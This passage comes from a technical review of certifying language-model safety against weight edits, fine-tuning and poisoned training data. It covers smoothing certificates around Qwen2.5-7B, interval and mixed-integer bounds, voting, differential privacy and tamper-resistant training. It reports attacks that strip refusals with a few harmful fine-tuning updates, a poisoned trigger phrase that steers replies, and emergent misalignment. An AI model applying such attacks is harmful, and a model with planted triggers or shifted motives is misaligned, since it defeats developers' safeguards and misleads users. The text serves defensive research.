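There is no obvious way to prove this for a large language model. The bound from *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs* gets looser as the distance from the original grows. For the box with corners 447 away, keeping the rise in safety loss below 0.10 would require the loss to change by less than about 0.0002 per unit of distance in every direction. Researchers have certified a ball around one language model, Qwen2.5-7B, but a ball containing this whole box would need a radius of 447. A box certificate could also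 miss some copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, standard methods that can move some weights further than half a step because they do more than round each weight to its nearest grid point.

Developers could also publish official quantized versions of their models. They would test each one, fix any that had become less safe, and publish a digital fingerprint so that users could confirm they had the right file. This suits quantization well because there are few standard formats. People could still make or download unofficial copies, and the approach relies on the developer's honesty, so outside evaluators would still need to test the official files. Kaya recommends using 8 bits where a device has enough memory.

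None of this works as well for merging, because no developer can list the possible merges in advance. The people who make a merge can test it, and so can the site that hosts it. But sites would have to test a huge number of models, and Casper and colleagues note that sites can already struggle to find and remove models that break their content rules.

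## A certificate for a ball around Qwen2.5-7B

Tests cover only the descendants that someone has made, so a claim about every model in a set needs a proof. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* gives one for a ball around the released weights of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model with about 7.6 billion weights. The proof builds on an observation about how well large models tolerate random noise.

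### Random directions

To move the model in a random direction, the researchers drew one random number per weight from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. They multiplied these numbers by a small scale α and added them to the weights. At α = 0.001, a typical weight moves by about 0.001. They tested the resulting model, then increased α and tested again.

The scores stayed flat at first and then collapsed. The safety score, which is the share of safe answers to the harmful requests in AdvBench, stayed at 1 up to α = 0.001. The scores in mathematics and general knowledge stayed at 0.84 and 0.76 up to α = 0.0015. Coding was more fragile, and its score fell from 0.88 at the start to 0.80 at α = 0.003, 0.45 at 0.005 and 0 at 0.006.

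The researchers call the flat region a basin. Qwen2.5 models with more weights have wider basins. The 0.5-billion-weight version has no clear basin, and the 32-billion-weight version has one nearly twice as wide as that of Qwen2.5-7B. The flatness depends partly on scoring each answer only as right or wrong. The model's loss on text rises smoothly with noise, so the model can become less sure of an answer without changing it.

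Models were less stable in other tests. Random noise reduced the safety of the Llama model that Liu and colleagues tested, and it shifted the behaviour of Kaya's copies in both directions. AdvBench consists of plain harmful requests, which are probably easier to refuse than many of the prompts in those tests.

A few directions might not represent a space with billions of dimensions, so the researchers also ran a statistical test of whether random directions keep the safety score perfect. If only 90% of directions did, 44 random directions in a row would all do so less than 1% of the time. A tester who saw 44 successes in a row could therefore be 99% confident that more than 90% of directions keep the score perfect, however many dimensions there are. The researchers took 100,000 samples and reported 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions keep the score perfect at a noise level of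 0.01.

That noise level is hard to reconcile with the other measurements, in which coding performance had already fallen to zero at 0.006. The researchers also give the noise level behind their certificate as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. A misplaced decimal point would explain both problems. The calculations below use 0.003, which fits the measurements better. Whichever value is right, an attacker can search for a direction in the remaining 10% instead of picking one at random.

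### The worst direction and real fine-tuning

The researchers looked for the worst direction by using gradients to increase the model's errors, while keeping the total change the same length as the random noise. (Length, or distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights.) In every model they tried, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. This shows that a disastrous direction exists, but not how small a step in that direction is enough to cause the collapse. If the steps matched those in the random test, the smallest was already about 44 long. A limit on lost ability would also exclude a collapsed model from the reachable set.

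Fine-tuning directions are more informative than random ones. For each of three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers drew a straight line from the original weights through the fine-tuned weights, extended it to the length of the random noise, and tested models along it.

- Along the line to Qwen2.5-7B-1M, Alibaba's own version for long documents, the scores behaved much as they did in random directions.
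- The line to a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, the set of ordinary instructions, had a narrower flat region with a steeper edge.
- The third version had ten updates on AdvBench and learned to begin its answers with "Sure, here is". Along this line, safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities held up.

The third line leads to the kind of descendant an attacker wants. It is also consistent with how few updates Qi and colleagues needed to break a Llama model's refusals.

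The researchers found a similar pattern in the direction of training on insecure code. Safety degraded sooner than in the secure-code direction, while general knowledge held up equally well. They offer this as an explanation of emergent misalignment. However, the evidence is indirect, because AdvBench measures responses to harmful requests and emergent misalignment mainly concerns bad behavior on harmless ones.

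### Smoothing a score over the weights

These experiments describe only the directions that the researchers tried. To cover all of them, they used randomized smoothing, a technique that others developed to protect image classifiers against small changes to the image. They applied it to the weights instead:

1. Add fresh random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight.
2. Score the noised model on a benchmark that runs from 0 to 1.
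3. Repeat with new noise many times and average the scores. This average is the smoothed score, p.
4. After someone changes the weights, calculate the smoothed score around the new weights in the same way.

If the change has length d, then

smoothed score after the change ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ(1.28) is about 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28.

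The noised models form a cloud centred on the released weights. Suppose 90% of the cloud is safe and 10% is unsafe. Fine-tuning moves the centre by a distance d. If d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so most of the new cloud consists of models that were already common in the old one.

In the defender's worst case, the unsafe models are the 10% of the cloud furthest in the direction of the move. The boundary of this unsafe region is 1.28σ from the original centre. After the cloud moves a distance d, the boundary is only 1.28σ − d from the new centre, so a larger share of the cloud is unsafe. The formula gives the share that remains safe.

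This argument doesn't depend on how the change was made or how the network works. The bound therefore holds whether the change comes from a hospital's fine-tuning run, a direct edit, or an adversary who knows the model completely and chooses the worst possible direction.

### How small the certified ball is

The researchers established that Qwen2.5-7B has a smoothed safety score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. With these values, the guaranteed score is 0.83 after a change of length 0.001 and 0.61 after 0.003. It falls to 0.5 at about 0.0038:

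1.28 × 0.003 ≈ 0.0038

At 0.01, the guaranteed score is only 0.02.

The noise has a length of about 0.003 × √7,600,000,000, or roughly 260 (the reported figure is 251). That is about 68,000 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 0.5. The guarantee covers a much shorter distance because the noise is spread over 7.6 billion directions and usually moves the model by only about 0.003 in any one of them. An attacker can put the whole change into one harmful direction, where the model has been tested only to a distance of a few thousandths.

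The researchers measured how far real changes moved the weights:

| Change to Qwen2.5-7B | Distance | Multiple of 0.0038 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten updates on AdvBench | 0.071 | 18 |
| Alpaca, low learning rate | 0.25 | 65 |
| Alpaca, higher learning rate | 3.14 | 820 |
| Going back to the base model | 26 | 6,800 |
| Official long-document version | 152 | 40,000 |
| Random noise at σ = 0.003 | about 260 | 68,000 |

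All the fine-tuned models are far outside the certified ball. Even the shortest run, the harmful one, went 18 times as far as the distance at which the guarantee falls to 0.5, so the guaranteed score for its final model is practically zero. The researchers extended the line well beyond where the ten updates stopped, so safety may not yet have collapsed at that point, but the certificate cannot rule out that it had.

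They respond that the certified distance is only a lower limit, and that ordinary fine-tuning can go much further without damage because it does not follow the worst direction. They also argue that common fine-tuning runs stay inside the basin because they move the model a shorter distance than the noise does. This is reasonable for the long-document version. But the harmful run moves the model the least of any in the table, and the base model, from before chat training, is only a tenth as far away as the noise. Being closer than the noise is therefore poor evidence that a descendant has kept its safeguards.

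More testing would not make the ball much larger. If all 100,000 samples had been safe, the researchers could have claimed a smoothed score of about 0.99995, and the guaranteed score would have fallen to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.012. If the correct noise level were 0.03 instead of 0.003, the distance would be about 0.038. Both distances are shorter than the harmful run.

### What the guarantee leaves out

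The bound applies to the average score of noised models. Someone who fine-tunes the downloaded weights will normally run them without noise, and the bound doesn't cover that model. A company that sells fine-tuning could add noise to each customer's model before running it, so that the guarantee applied to the models people used. The noise would make the models less capable, since the coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at a noise level of 0.003, and the certified distance would still be shorter than the distance the weights move in any useful fine-tuning run.

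A company would probably add noise once instead of averaging over many noised copies. The researchers found that a single noised copy gave similar results in practice. They also give a theorem limiting how far one copy's score can fall below the average, but it requires a limit on how fast the original model's score changes with its weights. A benchmark score has no such limit because it jumps when an answer switches from safe to unsafe.

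The guarantee also covers only what the benchmark measures. The theorem applies to any score between 0 and 1, but each score needs its own certificate. This one covers plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks, dangerous knowledge or the model's goals. A smoothed score of 0.9 still allows unsafe answers to one request in ten.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of certificates for inputs in *Position*. Their example is a classifier that gives the same answer to everything and so gets a certificate for every input, even though many of its answers are wrong. Similarly, a language model that refused every request would get an excellent safety certificate. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guarantee" may lead people to skip other protections.

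Finally, the guarantee depends on distance, which an attacker can change by rescaling the weights without altering any output.

### Training a wider basin

The certified distance is proportional to σ, so the researchers propose training models to tolerate more noise. For this, each training update computes the gradient on a copy of the model with fresh noise added, then applies it to the original weights. They tried this on GPT-2-type models with 127 million weights, using noise of 0.01 during pre-training on web text.

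The method did widen the basin. Without noise, the new model's loss was slightly higher than a normally trained model's, at 3.11 against 3.05. With noise of 0.035, it was much lower, at 3.52 against 7.41. In longer training runs, the researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Alpaca and measured how much they had forgotten. Loss on the original web text rose from 2.94 to 3.49 for the normally trained model and from 2.97 to 3.37 for the new one. The new model learned the Alpaca task at nearly the same rate as the normally trained one, so it had not simply become harder to train.

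When the researchers moved two of the models step by step along the Alpaca direction, the normally trained one had a lower loss for the first few steps, and the one trained with the new method did better only further out. These models also had no safety training to lose, and nobody tried to corrupt them on purpose. If the method gave Qwen2.5-7B a smoothed safety score of 0.9 at σ = 0.01, the guaranteed score would fall to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.013, less than a fifth of the length of the harmful run.

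The researchers expect scale to help, because larger models have wider basins and some theory suggests that very wide networks need only tiny weight changes to learn a new task. They suggest that all fine-tuning might eventually happen inside the certified ball, where a model would learn new tasks without losing old ones. They accept that this is not yet true of current models.

This hope makes sense for a coding assistant that learns medicine, but harmful fine-tuning teaches a model to stop refusing, and a ball that guarantees refusal cannot contain such a model. If larger models can learn anything with smaller changes, their harmful fine-tuned versions may also be closer to the original.

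The refinement that Liu and colleagues added to safety training also aims to make safety less sensitive to changes in the weights. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) applies the idea to training on human preferences, to reduce unintended unsafe behaviour when the training data are noisy or differ from what the model encounters in use. Deliberate changes are harder to guard against, because the person making them can search for a direction in which the model is still sensitive.

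### Bounds that look inside the network

Randomized smoothing treats the model as a black box. Earlier methods calculated certificates layer by layer. For example, in *Towards Certificated Model Robustness Against Weight Perturbations*, Weng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) let every weight in a layer move by up to ε and calculated the lowest and highest values that each later unit could take.

Suppose each weight can change by up to ε = 0.1. If a unit receives an input of 2 through a weight of 0.5, its value lies between 0.8 and 1.2. If the next weight is 3, the result lies between 2.32 and 3.72, so the width of the range grows from 0.4 to 1.4 in one step. Weng and colleagues tightened these ranges by enclosing each rectifier between two straight lines. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change to the weights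 can alter the answer for that input. Weng and colleagues searched for the largest ε that passed this test.

They tested ten-layer image classifiers on four datasets and compared the certified ε with the changes made by a known attack. In the last layer, the certificate allowed each weight to move by 0.008 to 0.035, and the attack used changes 3 to 9 times larger. Three layers earlier, the certificate allowed only 0.000002 to 0.000004, and the attack's changes were thousands of times larger. The attack needed somewhat smaller changes in the earlier layers, but the gap widened mostly because the certificate gets looser with each layer that the ranges pass through.

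Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) derived a simpler bound in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*. Each layer can magnify an error from earlier layers by at most a factor that depends on the size of its weights, so they multiplied these factors together. If each factor is 5, three layers can magnify an error up to 125 times, and thirty layers can magnify it nearly 10²¹ times. Tsai and colleagues observed that this growth makes it practical to cover only small weight changes. They mainly tested a four-layer network that reads handwritten digits. Training with the bound made that network more resistant to an attack on its weights.

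Neither bound needs noise, so both cover the model that people would actually run. But a bound that loosens with every layer guarantees very little for a network the size of Qwen2.5-7B. The smoothing bound doesn't loosen with depth, though it assumes the worst possible arrangement of unsafe models, even if the real network is nothing like that.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) uses interval bounds to cover a larger set. The method looks for the largest box of weights in which a network provably keeps a chosen level of accuracy on its old task. A developer can then train the network on any data with any method, and move any weight that leaves the box back to the nearest edge. The trained network keeps the guaranteed accuracy, minus a small allowance because accuracy was measured on a limited sample.

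Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues applied this to a small digit-reading network and to the final layers of an image classifier. For language, they certified only a single layer that classifies text, for example as hateful or not, using the outputs of a large model whose weights stayed fixed. They explain that in a deep network the bounds would leave the early layers almost no room to change.

The paper suggests that the publisher of an open model could use the method to let others fine-tune it safely. This would work only for people who keep the weights inside the certified box.

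## Bounding what poisoned training data can do

The method in *Provably Safe Model Updates* forces training to stay inside a box of weights that a developer has already certified. A developer can also start from the training run and work out which weights it could have produced if some of the data had been bad. This calculation assumes the data budget described earlier, in which the trainer is honest and follows a known recipe, and at most n training examples differ from what they should have been. Altering training data to change the resulting model is called poisoning, but the calculation also covers honest mistakes such as wrong labels.

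*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents a version called Abstract Gradient Training. Apart from the data, the training recipe is fixed, including the starting weights, the order of the examples, the learning rate and the number of updates. The attacker may know all of this but can change only the data.

### Following a box through training

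The method runs ordinary training and keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight alongside it.

1. Set both limits of each weight to its starting value.
2. For each example in the batch, calculate the lowest and highest gradient that any weights within the limits could give. This means running the network forwards and backwards with ranges in place of numbers, much as Weng and colleagues did for the forward direction.
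3. For each weight, find the n examples whose alteration could raise the average gradient most, and assume the attacker altered exactly those. Do the same for lowering it.
4. Move the limits. The new lower limit is the old one minus the learning rate times the highest possible average gradient, and the new upper limit uses the lowest:

θ_low ← θ_low − η × g_high

θ_high ← θ_high − η × g_low

5. Repeat for every batch, then check how the model behaves over the whole final box.

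For a classifier, the last step is to apply Weng and colleagues' comparison of class scores to the final box. If a prediction passes, no allowed change to the training data could have altered it. The model's certified accuracy is the share of test examples for which its prediction is correct and passes this check.

An attacker who can replace an example with anything can make its gradient arbitrarily large. The trainer therefore has to clip every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ, so that an altered example adds at most κ to each entry of the sum. The guarantee holds with up to n altered examples in every batch, so it also holds with up to n in the whole dataset.

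This box moves with the training run, unlike the ball that smoothing over weights gives around Qwen2.5-7B. The box can end up far from the starting weights and still be small, so useful fine-tuning doesn't necessarily take the model outside it.

### An example with one weight

Suppose a model's output is its single weight θ. The loss on a label y is ½(θ − y)², so the gradient is θ − y. Training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.5 and uses the same four labels in every update. All four are 0.5, but an attacker may change one to anything between −1 and 1. If the attacker changes nothing, θ is 0.25 after the first update and 0.375 after the second.

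At the first update, the three untouched labels each give a gradient of −0.5, and the altered one gives a gradient between −1 and 1. The average is between −0.625 and −0.125, so θ ends up between 0.0625 and 0.3125. This range is exact, because the attacker can reach either end by choosing a label of −1 or 1.

At the second update, θ could be anywhere in that range. An untouched label gives a gradient between −0.4375 and −0.1875, and an altered one gives between −0.9375 and 1.3125. The average therefore lies between −0.5625 and 0.1875, and the new limits are

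0.0625 − 0.5 × 0.1875 ≈ −0.031

0.3125 + 0.5 × 0.5625 ≈ 0.594

The true range is narrower. If m is the average label, which lies between 0.125 and 0.625, the update simplifies to

θ − 0.5 × (θ − m) = 0.5θ + 0.5m

A label of −1 both times gives 0.094, and a label of 1 both times gives 0.469. The interval method got −0.031 by starting from θ = 0.0625 and subtracting a gradient that is possible only at θ = 0.3125. The weight can't have both values at once, but interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of θ as unrelated.

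This matters for the verdict because if the model counted as safe whenever θ was above zero, every poisoned run would be safe, but the method couldn't certify that.

Each further update multiplies the width of the calculated range by 1.5 and adds 0.25, while the true range settles down:

| Updates | Width of true range | Width from intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
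| 5 | 0.48 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 28 |

Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) point out in *MIBP-Cert* that the interval can only grow, even after training has converged, because the update subtracts one range from another.

Larger batches help by diluting the altered examples. With one altered label in 400 instead of one in four, the width after ten updates would be about 0.28. The range grows at the same rate but starts a hundred times narrower.

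### What the interval method has certified

The 2024 experiments used small models, or the last part of a larger one.

| Task | Weights trained | Training data | Batch size | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | Whole network, usually one hidden layer of 50 units | 2.05 million records | 10,000 | 1 |
| Handwritten digits | One linear layer on 32 features | 60,000 images | 60,000 | 3 |
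| Retinal scans | Final layers of a small image network | 97,477 scans | 6,000 | 2 |
| Steering a car | Final layers of an image network | 31,573 images | 10,000 | 2 |

On the electricity task, Sosnin and colleagues got a meaningful limit on the model's error even when the attacker could slightly alter every record. The limit was looser for wider or deeper networks, and it loosened faster at higher learning rates.

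In the retinal task, the model already recognised some eye conditions, and fine-tuning added a new one. Half of each batch, 3,000 scans, showed the new condition. About 600 of those had to be mislabelled before certified accuracy fell to the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. With more mislabelled scans than that, a hospital would have a better guarantee if it skipped the fine-tuning. Certificates against hidden triggers were much weaker. Even with clean training data, certified accuracy fell below 50% when the attacker could change each input by 0.009 at test time.

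On the digit task, Abstract Gradient Training was compared with a method that splits the data among 3,000 models and has them vote. Voting gave a stronger guarantee at every poisoning budget, but it took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds and needed 3,000 times the storage.

These training runs are short and use huge batches, and the digit classifier had only three updates. The researchers say that meaningful guarantees often need larger batches or fewer passes than people normally use, and that the bounds are particularly loose for the usual loss on problems with many classes. A language model is close to the worst case in all these respects because it is deep, trains for many updates, and chooses each token from tens of thousands of possibilities.

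Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) came closest to applying the method to a language model in *Abstract Gradient Training*, which extends it. They trained a small network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using numbers that GPT-2, an early language model, had produced for each of 40,000 reviews. GPT-2's own weights stayed fixed, so the box covered only the small network.

### Keeping the connections between steps

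The looseness in the one-weight example disappears if the calculation treats both appearances of θ as the same number. A mixed-integer program can do this. It is a set of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and a solver searches for the largest or smallest value a chosen quantity can take under those constraints. Here the equations describe the training updates, and variables that are either 0 or 1 indicate which examples the attacker altered and which rectifiers in the network are switched on.

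*MIBP-Cert* describes one update exactly in this way. It then solves two optimization problems for each weight, for its lowest and highest values, and passes only those limits to the next update. In the one-weight example, this gives the true range after two updates, 0.094 to 0.469.

Lorenz and colleagues tested the method on "two moons", a toy problem with two interleaved crescents of points, and let the attacker shift every training point by a small amount. For the smallest shifts, it did no better than interval methods. For the largest, it certified 81.4% accuracy, compared with 69.0% and 71.5% for two earlier methods. It took about 19 seconds per pass at the smallest shift, while the others took 0.04 seconds or less.

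Because the constraints can describe almost any kind of bad data, the method also works for accidental errors. In a survey of older people's health, some respondents didn't answer the questions about mental health. Lorenz and colleagues allowed the missing answers to take any value and found that 98.6% of the model's predictions could not change. When they allowed for people overstating their mental health by one grade, 91.5% could not change.

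Computing time grows quickly with network size, though. One pass took 0.75 seconds for a network with 27 weights and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. A model with 7.6 billion weights would need over 15 billion separate optimisations for every update.

Passing on only a range for each weight also loses information, because it allows combinations of weights that no single training run could produce. Sosnin and colleagues measured this in their 2025 paper by adding up the widths of the ranges for a ten-weight classifier, trained for 14 updates on 128 points, where the attacker could flip one label.

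| Method | Total width | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear approximation, all 14 updates together | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
| Exact, one update at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Exact, five updates at a time | 52.2 | 15 hours |
| Exact, all 14 updates together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The problem was small enough to try every possible label flip. For each weight, some flip pushed it to the limit given by the last method. So most of the looseness in this example came from ignoring how each update depends on the others, and treating each update exactly removed less than half of it.

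Unfortunately, the links between updates are also what make the problem large. For a plain network with L layers of W units, trained on N examples for T updates with batches of B, the number of yes/no variables grows as

W × L × B × T + N

and the number of constraints that multiply two unknowns together grows as

W² × L × T + W × L × B × T

A model with 32 layers of 4,096 units, trained for 100 updates on batches of 64, would need roughly 840 million yes/no variables and 54 billion constraints. A real language model would need more, because it processes every token of an example separately. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of yes/no variables.

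### Finding the worst attack exactly

All these methods compute a range of weights and then work out how a model in that range could behave. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) skips the range of weights. It puts the attacker's choices, every training update and the final test into one mixed-integer program and solves for the most damage the attacker can do.

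Any attack the solver finds gives a lower bound on the damage poisoning can do, and a relaxed version of the problem gives an upper bound. When the bounds meet, the certificate is exact and the solver has found the worst attack. If time runs out first, the upper bound is still a valid guarantee.

The tests used a single linear layer, between 80 and 320 training examples, and a one-hour limit. On a two-moons problem with 100 points, the solver proved its answer optimal only for attacks that flipped up to five labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels from 100 and 1.2 billion ways to choose six, so exact answers are available only for small attacks. The older interval methods certified 0% accuracy in all these settings because the datasets were so small.

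This is useful for finding where less compute-intensive certificates lose precision. It is very far from being able to certify the training of a language model, and none of the results suggests that faster computers alone would make that possible.

### Splitting the data and voting

Voting avoids the problem by changing how the model learns. A developer splits the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each. The models vote on every answer. An altered example can corrupt only the model trained on its shard, and the certificate assumes that a corrupted model does whatever the attacker wants, so nobody has to know how training works.

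Corrupting one model can take a vote from the leading answer and give it to the runner-up, which closes the gap by two. If the leader has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the answer survives k altered examples whenever

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

If 20 models vote 13, 4 and 3 for three answers, the gap between the top two is 9, and altering four training examples cannot change the winning answer.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) adapts this to language models. It distinguishes stability, where the attacker can't change the answer, from validity, where the attacker can't produce a particular harmful answer. Validity is easier to guarantee. In the vote above, an attacker who wants a fourth answer that nobody voted for has to take seven votes from the leader, so altering six examples is not enough.

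A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the earlier ones, so the models vote on each token before any of them generates the next. The guarantee for a whole passage is only as strong as the weakest guarantee for any of its tokens.

In their largest experiment, they fine-tuned a language model with about a billion weights to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 examples into 500 shards of 100 and trained a LoRA adapter on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to alter at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool, which is about the highest guarantee possible with 500 shards.

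The system chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. But the certificate guarantees only that the choice would not change, so it also covers wrong choices. On one graphics processor, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would recover the speed but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but reduced the median guarantee to 163 examples and accuracy to 54%.

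The experiments also covered preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. They used 20 shards of a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and models with 1 to 4 billion weights. With 20 models, no guarantee can cover more than nine altered examples. At that limit, simple voting certified that the first token of the answer would stay the same for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. Adding a run-off between the top two answers raised this to 42–62%.

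The validity test measured how far into a specific unsafe reply the attacker could be kept from steering the model. The average certified length was 20 to 25 tokens with one altered example and 8 or 9 tokens with nine altered examples.

Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on examples of correct answers, is much more secure than preference training, but their evidence is weak. The supervised models chose among 150 tools and had 500 shards, while the preference-trained models wrote open-ended replies and had 20 shards. Either difference could explain the gap. A fair test would use both kinds of training on the same task with the same number of shards.

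### A measured drop in attack success

In the same paper, Ghitu and Wicker also tested an ordinary attack. They poisoned 10% of the preference data so that the phrase "What do you think?" would make a model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. They scored the attack by how much more often the subject came up than with a cleanly trained model. In the hardest cases, voting among 20 models reduced the score from what they summarise as 40–48% to below 6%. The highest single-model score fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. Voting lowered the score in all 24 comparisons, though one of the three models had resisted the attack fairly well without it.

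These figures are test results, not guarantees. Poison in 10% of the data would almost certainly reach all 20 shards, and the certificate covers at most nine altered examples. An attacker who knew about the voting might also do better.

Voting may not explain the whole effect either. The single model trained for 5,000 updates on the full dataset, but each of the 20 models trained for only 250 updates on its own shard. Each of them therefore saw far less poison and may have had too little training to learn the trigger. Comparing the vote with one model trained for 250 updates on one shard would help separate the two explanations.

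### Certificates from differential privacy

Another way to limit the effect of each example is to add random noise during training. This is usually done to protect privacy, and the standard guarantee, differential privacy, says how much one person's data can change the outcome. Let A and B be datasets that differ in one example, and let S be any set of possible trained models. Training is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if

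P(training on A gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on B gives a model in S) + δ

To turn this into a statement about poisoning, let S be the set of unsafe models, and suppose for simplicity that δ is zero. Changing one example multiplies the chance of an unsafe model by at most e^ε. Changing n examples one after another applies the limit n times:

P(unsafe, poisoned data) ≤ e^(nε) × P(unsafe, clean data)

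If ε is 1 and clean data give an unsafe model once in 10,000 runs, then five altered examples can raise the chance to at most about 1.5%. With ten, the bound exceeds 100%, so it sets no limit. A smaller ε would give a useful bound for more altered examples, but it needs more noise, which usually makes the model worse.

This certificate doesn't depend on the number of layers, and it covers the trained weights themselves, so the trainer can release a single model. Its weak point is that it needs an estimate of the chance that clean data produces an unsafe model, and nobody could afford to train a large model 10,000 times to get one. The guarantee also depends on the trainer's random noise, so it wouldn't hold against an insider who could rerun the training and keep the worst result.

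The connection also works in reverse. Sosnin and colleagues used their interval bounds to show that many of a model's predictions would barely change if a few training examples changed, so those predictions needed much less noise to be private. In some tests, accuracy stayed close to the noise-free model's with a privacy parameter ε up to ten times smaller than the standard method needed.

### Whose changes these certificates cover

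These certificates fit a developer that keeps training its own model on data it only partly trusts, such as web pages or outside contractors' work. The developer chooses the recipe, and an attacker might control only a few examples. Besides refusal, the certified property could in principle be any measurable part of the model's conduct, including the kind of goal that Baines and colleagues tested.

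In their experiment, changing 164 of the 8,192 training examples was enough to switch the model's motive. Ruling out such a switch would take a certificate with a budget of at least 164 altered examples, and no correct certificate for that training recipe could guarantee the motive against that many. Voting could provide the guarantee, but only with at least 329 shards. Each model would then learn from about 25 examples, which may be too few to learn the task.

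Certificates against poisoned data suit a fine-tuning service less well than they first appear to. Although the company controls the recipe, the customer usually supplies all the data. When Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5's safeguards with ten harmful examples, those ten were the entire dataset, so n equaled the number of examples. A voting certificate guarantees nothing in that case, because the attacker controls every shard. Abstract Gradient Training with clipping would still give a box, since no weight can move by more than η × κ in one update, but the company would have to prove that every model in the box is safe. The certificates are more useful to an honest customer whose data came from many sources.

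Voting certificates also differ from a verdict issued before release, because each certificate covers a single answer and the strength of its guarantee is known only after the models have voted. A company could use this to send weakly supported answers to a person for checking, for instance before an AI agent transfers money.

For open weights, these guarantees end at release, because whoever downloads the model chooses how to train it further. If the developer released 500 voting models, an attacker could take one and ignore the rest. The developer can still certify the training it did before release, which would help users who worry that someone tampered with the data.

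## Training against simulated attackers

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can attack the model and adjust the weights until the attack stops working. Researchers have built many defences on this idea or close variants of it. None comes with a proof, but their designers hope that a model that resists the simulated attacks will also resist others, and several teams have tested whether it does.

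### How Tampering Attack Resistance works

Henderson and colleagues tried an early version of the idea, called MLAC, on a very small language model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed it for chat models. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance or TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training or unlearning, and then repeats four steps:

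1. Copy the current weights θ and fine-tune the copy for 64 updates, as an attacker might. Call the result θ′.
2. Measure how far the attack succeeded with a "tamper-resistance loss", and calculate its gradient at θ′.
3. Calculate another gradient, at θ, that preserves the model's ability on ordinary text.
4. Apply both gradients to θ and discard the copy.

The first step is the inner loop, in which the developer plays the attacker. The outer loop, which changes the weights that the developer will release, ran 750 times for dangerous knowledge and 100 times for refusal. It looks for weights θ that minimise

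λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

The average is over the simulated attacks, L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight the two aims. L_retain combines the usual loss on ordinary text with a penalty for activations that drift from those of the starting model.

Computing the exact gradient requires tracking how a small change in θ affects all 64 of the attacker's updates. TAR avoids this by treating the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it applies the gradient computed at θ′ directly to θ.

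Suppose a model has one weight and is safe while that weight is at least 1, and an attacker lowers the weight by 0.005 per update. A simulated attack of 64 updates lowers it by 0.32, so the outer loop raises the weight to 1.32. The simulated attack now fails, but an attack of 65 updates succeeds. A real network can resist attacks longer than the simulated one, but the objective doesn't require it to.

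The choice of tamper-resistance loss made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, as in MLAC, the loss shot up during the first few attack updates and then fell quickly, so the attacker recovered. For dangerous knowledge, they instead trained the attacked model towards high entropy, meaning predictions spread evenly over the possible next words. This eventually blocked the simulated attacker at all 64 updates. For refusal, they used a loss that favours refusals over harmful answers.

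### TAR's results

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the knowledge version on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with WMDP, multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for weapons-related knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%. They used 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other subjects, varying the data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The attacks ran for 500 updates by default. In the table, "Best rival" means the lowest score among four other defences, and the MMLU scores exclude subjects related to the restricted one. All figures in the table are percentages.

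| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Best rival after attack (average) | MMLU, no defence | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

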